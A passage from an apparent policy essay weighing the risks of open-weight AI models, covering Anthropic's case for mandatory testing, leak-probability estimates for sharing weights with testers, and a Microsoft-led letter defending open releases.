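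On this view, people should measure the inputs through testing instead of guessing them, and use the results to decide whether open models are riskier and whether anything can be done about it. Anthropic does think one input, the harm from making a dangerous model public, could be enormous in biology. An attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence such as a vaccination campaign takes years even when everything goes well. If that is right, the harm from making such a model public would be far above any of the limits in the table.

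Anthropic concedes that the tests would have to be global to work, which means that China would have to take part. It doesn't discuss another difficulty, which is that mandatory testing would multiply the number of times developers share their models. If 20 models a year each went to four testers as copies, with a 0.5% chance of a leak per copy, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 33%. If the testers used hosted access instead, with a 0.05% chance of a leak per tester for each model, it would be about 4%. A law requiring testing should therefore specify where the weights stay, or it could cause the leaks it was meant to make less harmful.

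Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published on 24 July 2026, makes the case for fewer restrictions. More than 200 organisations signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Nvidia, but not Anthropic or Thinking Machines. The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still argue for keeping open models legal, because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of comparable strength to find and fix weaknesses.

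Supporters of open weights would assign less harm to public availability, and might count it as a net benefit for some models. They would also expect publication to expose flaws, since thousands of outsiders can examine an open model and only a handful of testers see a closed one before launch. Anthropic disputes the first point and thinks it at least as likely that wide access helps attackers more than defenders.

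The evidence from hacking is mixed. The Firefox experiment shows an open model helping attackers cheaply, but Mozilla's own engineers could use the same model to find out which fixes are most urgent. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October 2026, leading Lambert, whose newsletter business had signed the letter, to reconsider his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). His best guess was that more people and money were going into patching, and he read reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. Both sides would expect a burst of disclosures, because defenders disclose the holes they find and attackers who find one eventually get noticed.

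The letter also says that closed models aren't inherently safe, because intruders can break in. This is true, as the break-in at Fireworks AI showed, but it makes little difference to the decision about testers. If thieves already had a 5% chance of getting the weights, sending testers a copy would add almost as much risk as it would if the developer's own copy couldn't be stolen. Only a developer that expected to lose its weights anyway could treat the extra risk as unimportant, and it should probably fix its security first.

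The argument about defenders also applies much better to a release than to a leak. Most security companies won't use a leaked model because of the legal risk and the chance of malware, but those concerns don't stop attackers. Even a developer that agreed with the whole letter should expect a leak to favor attackers more than publishing the same weights would.
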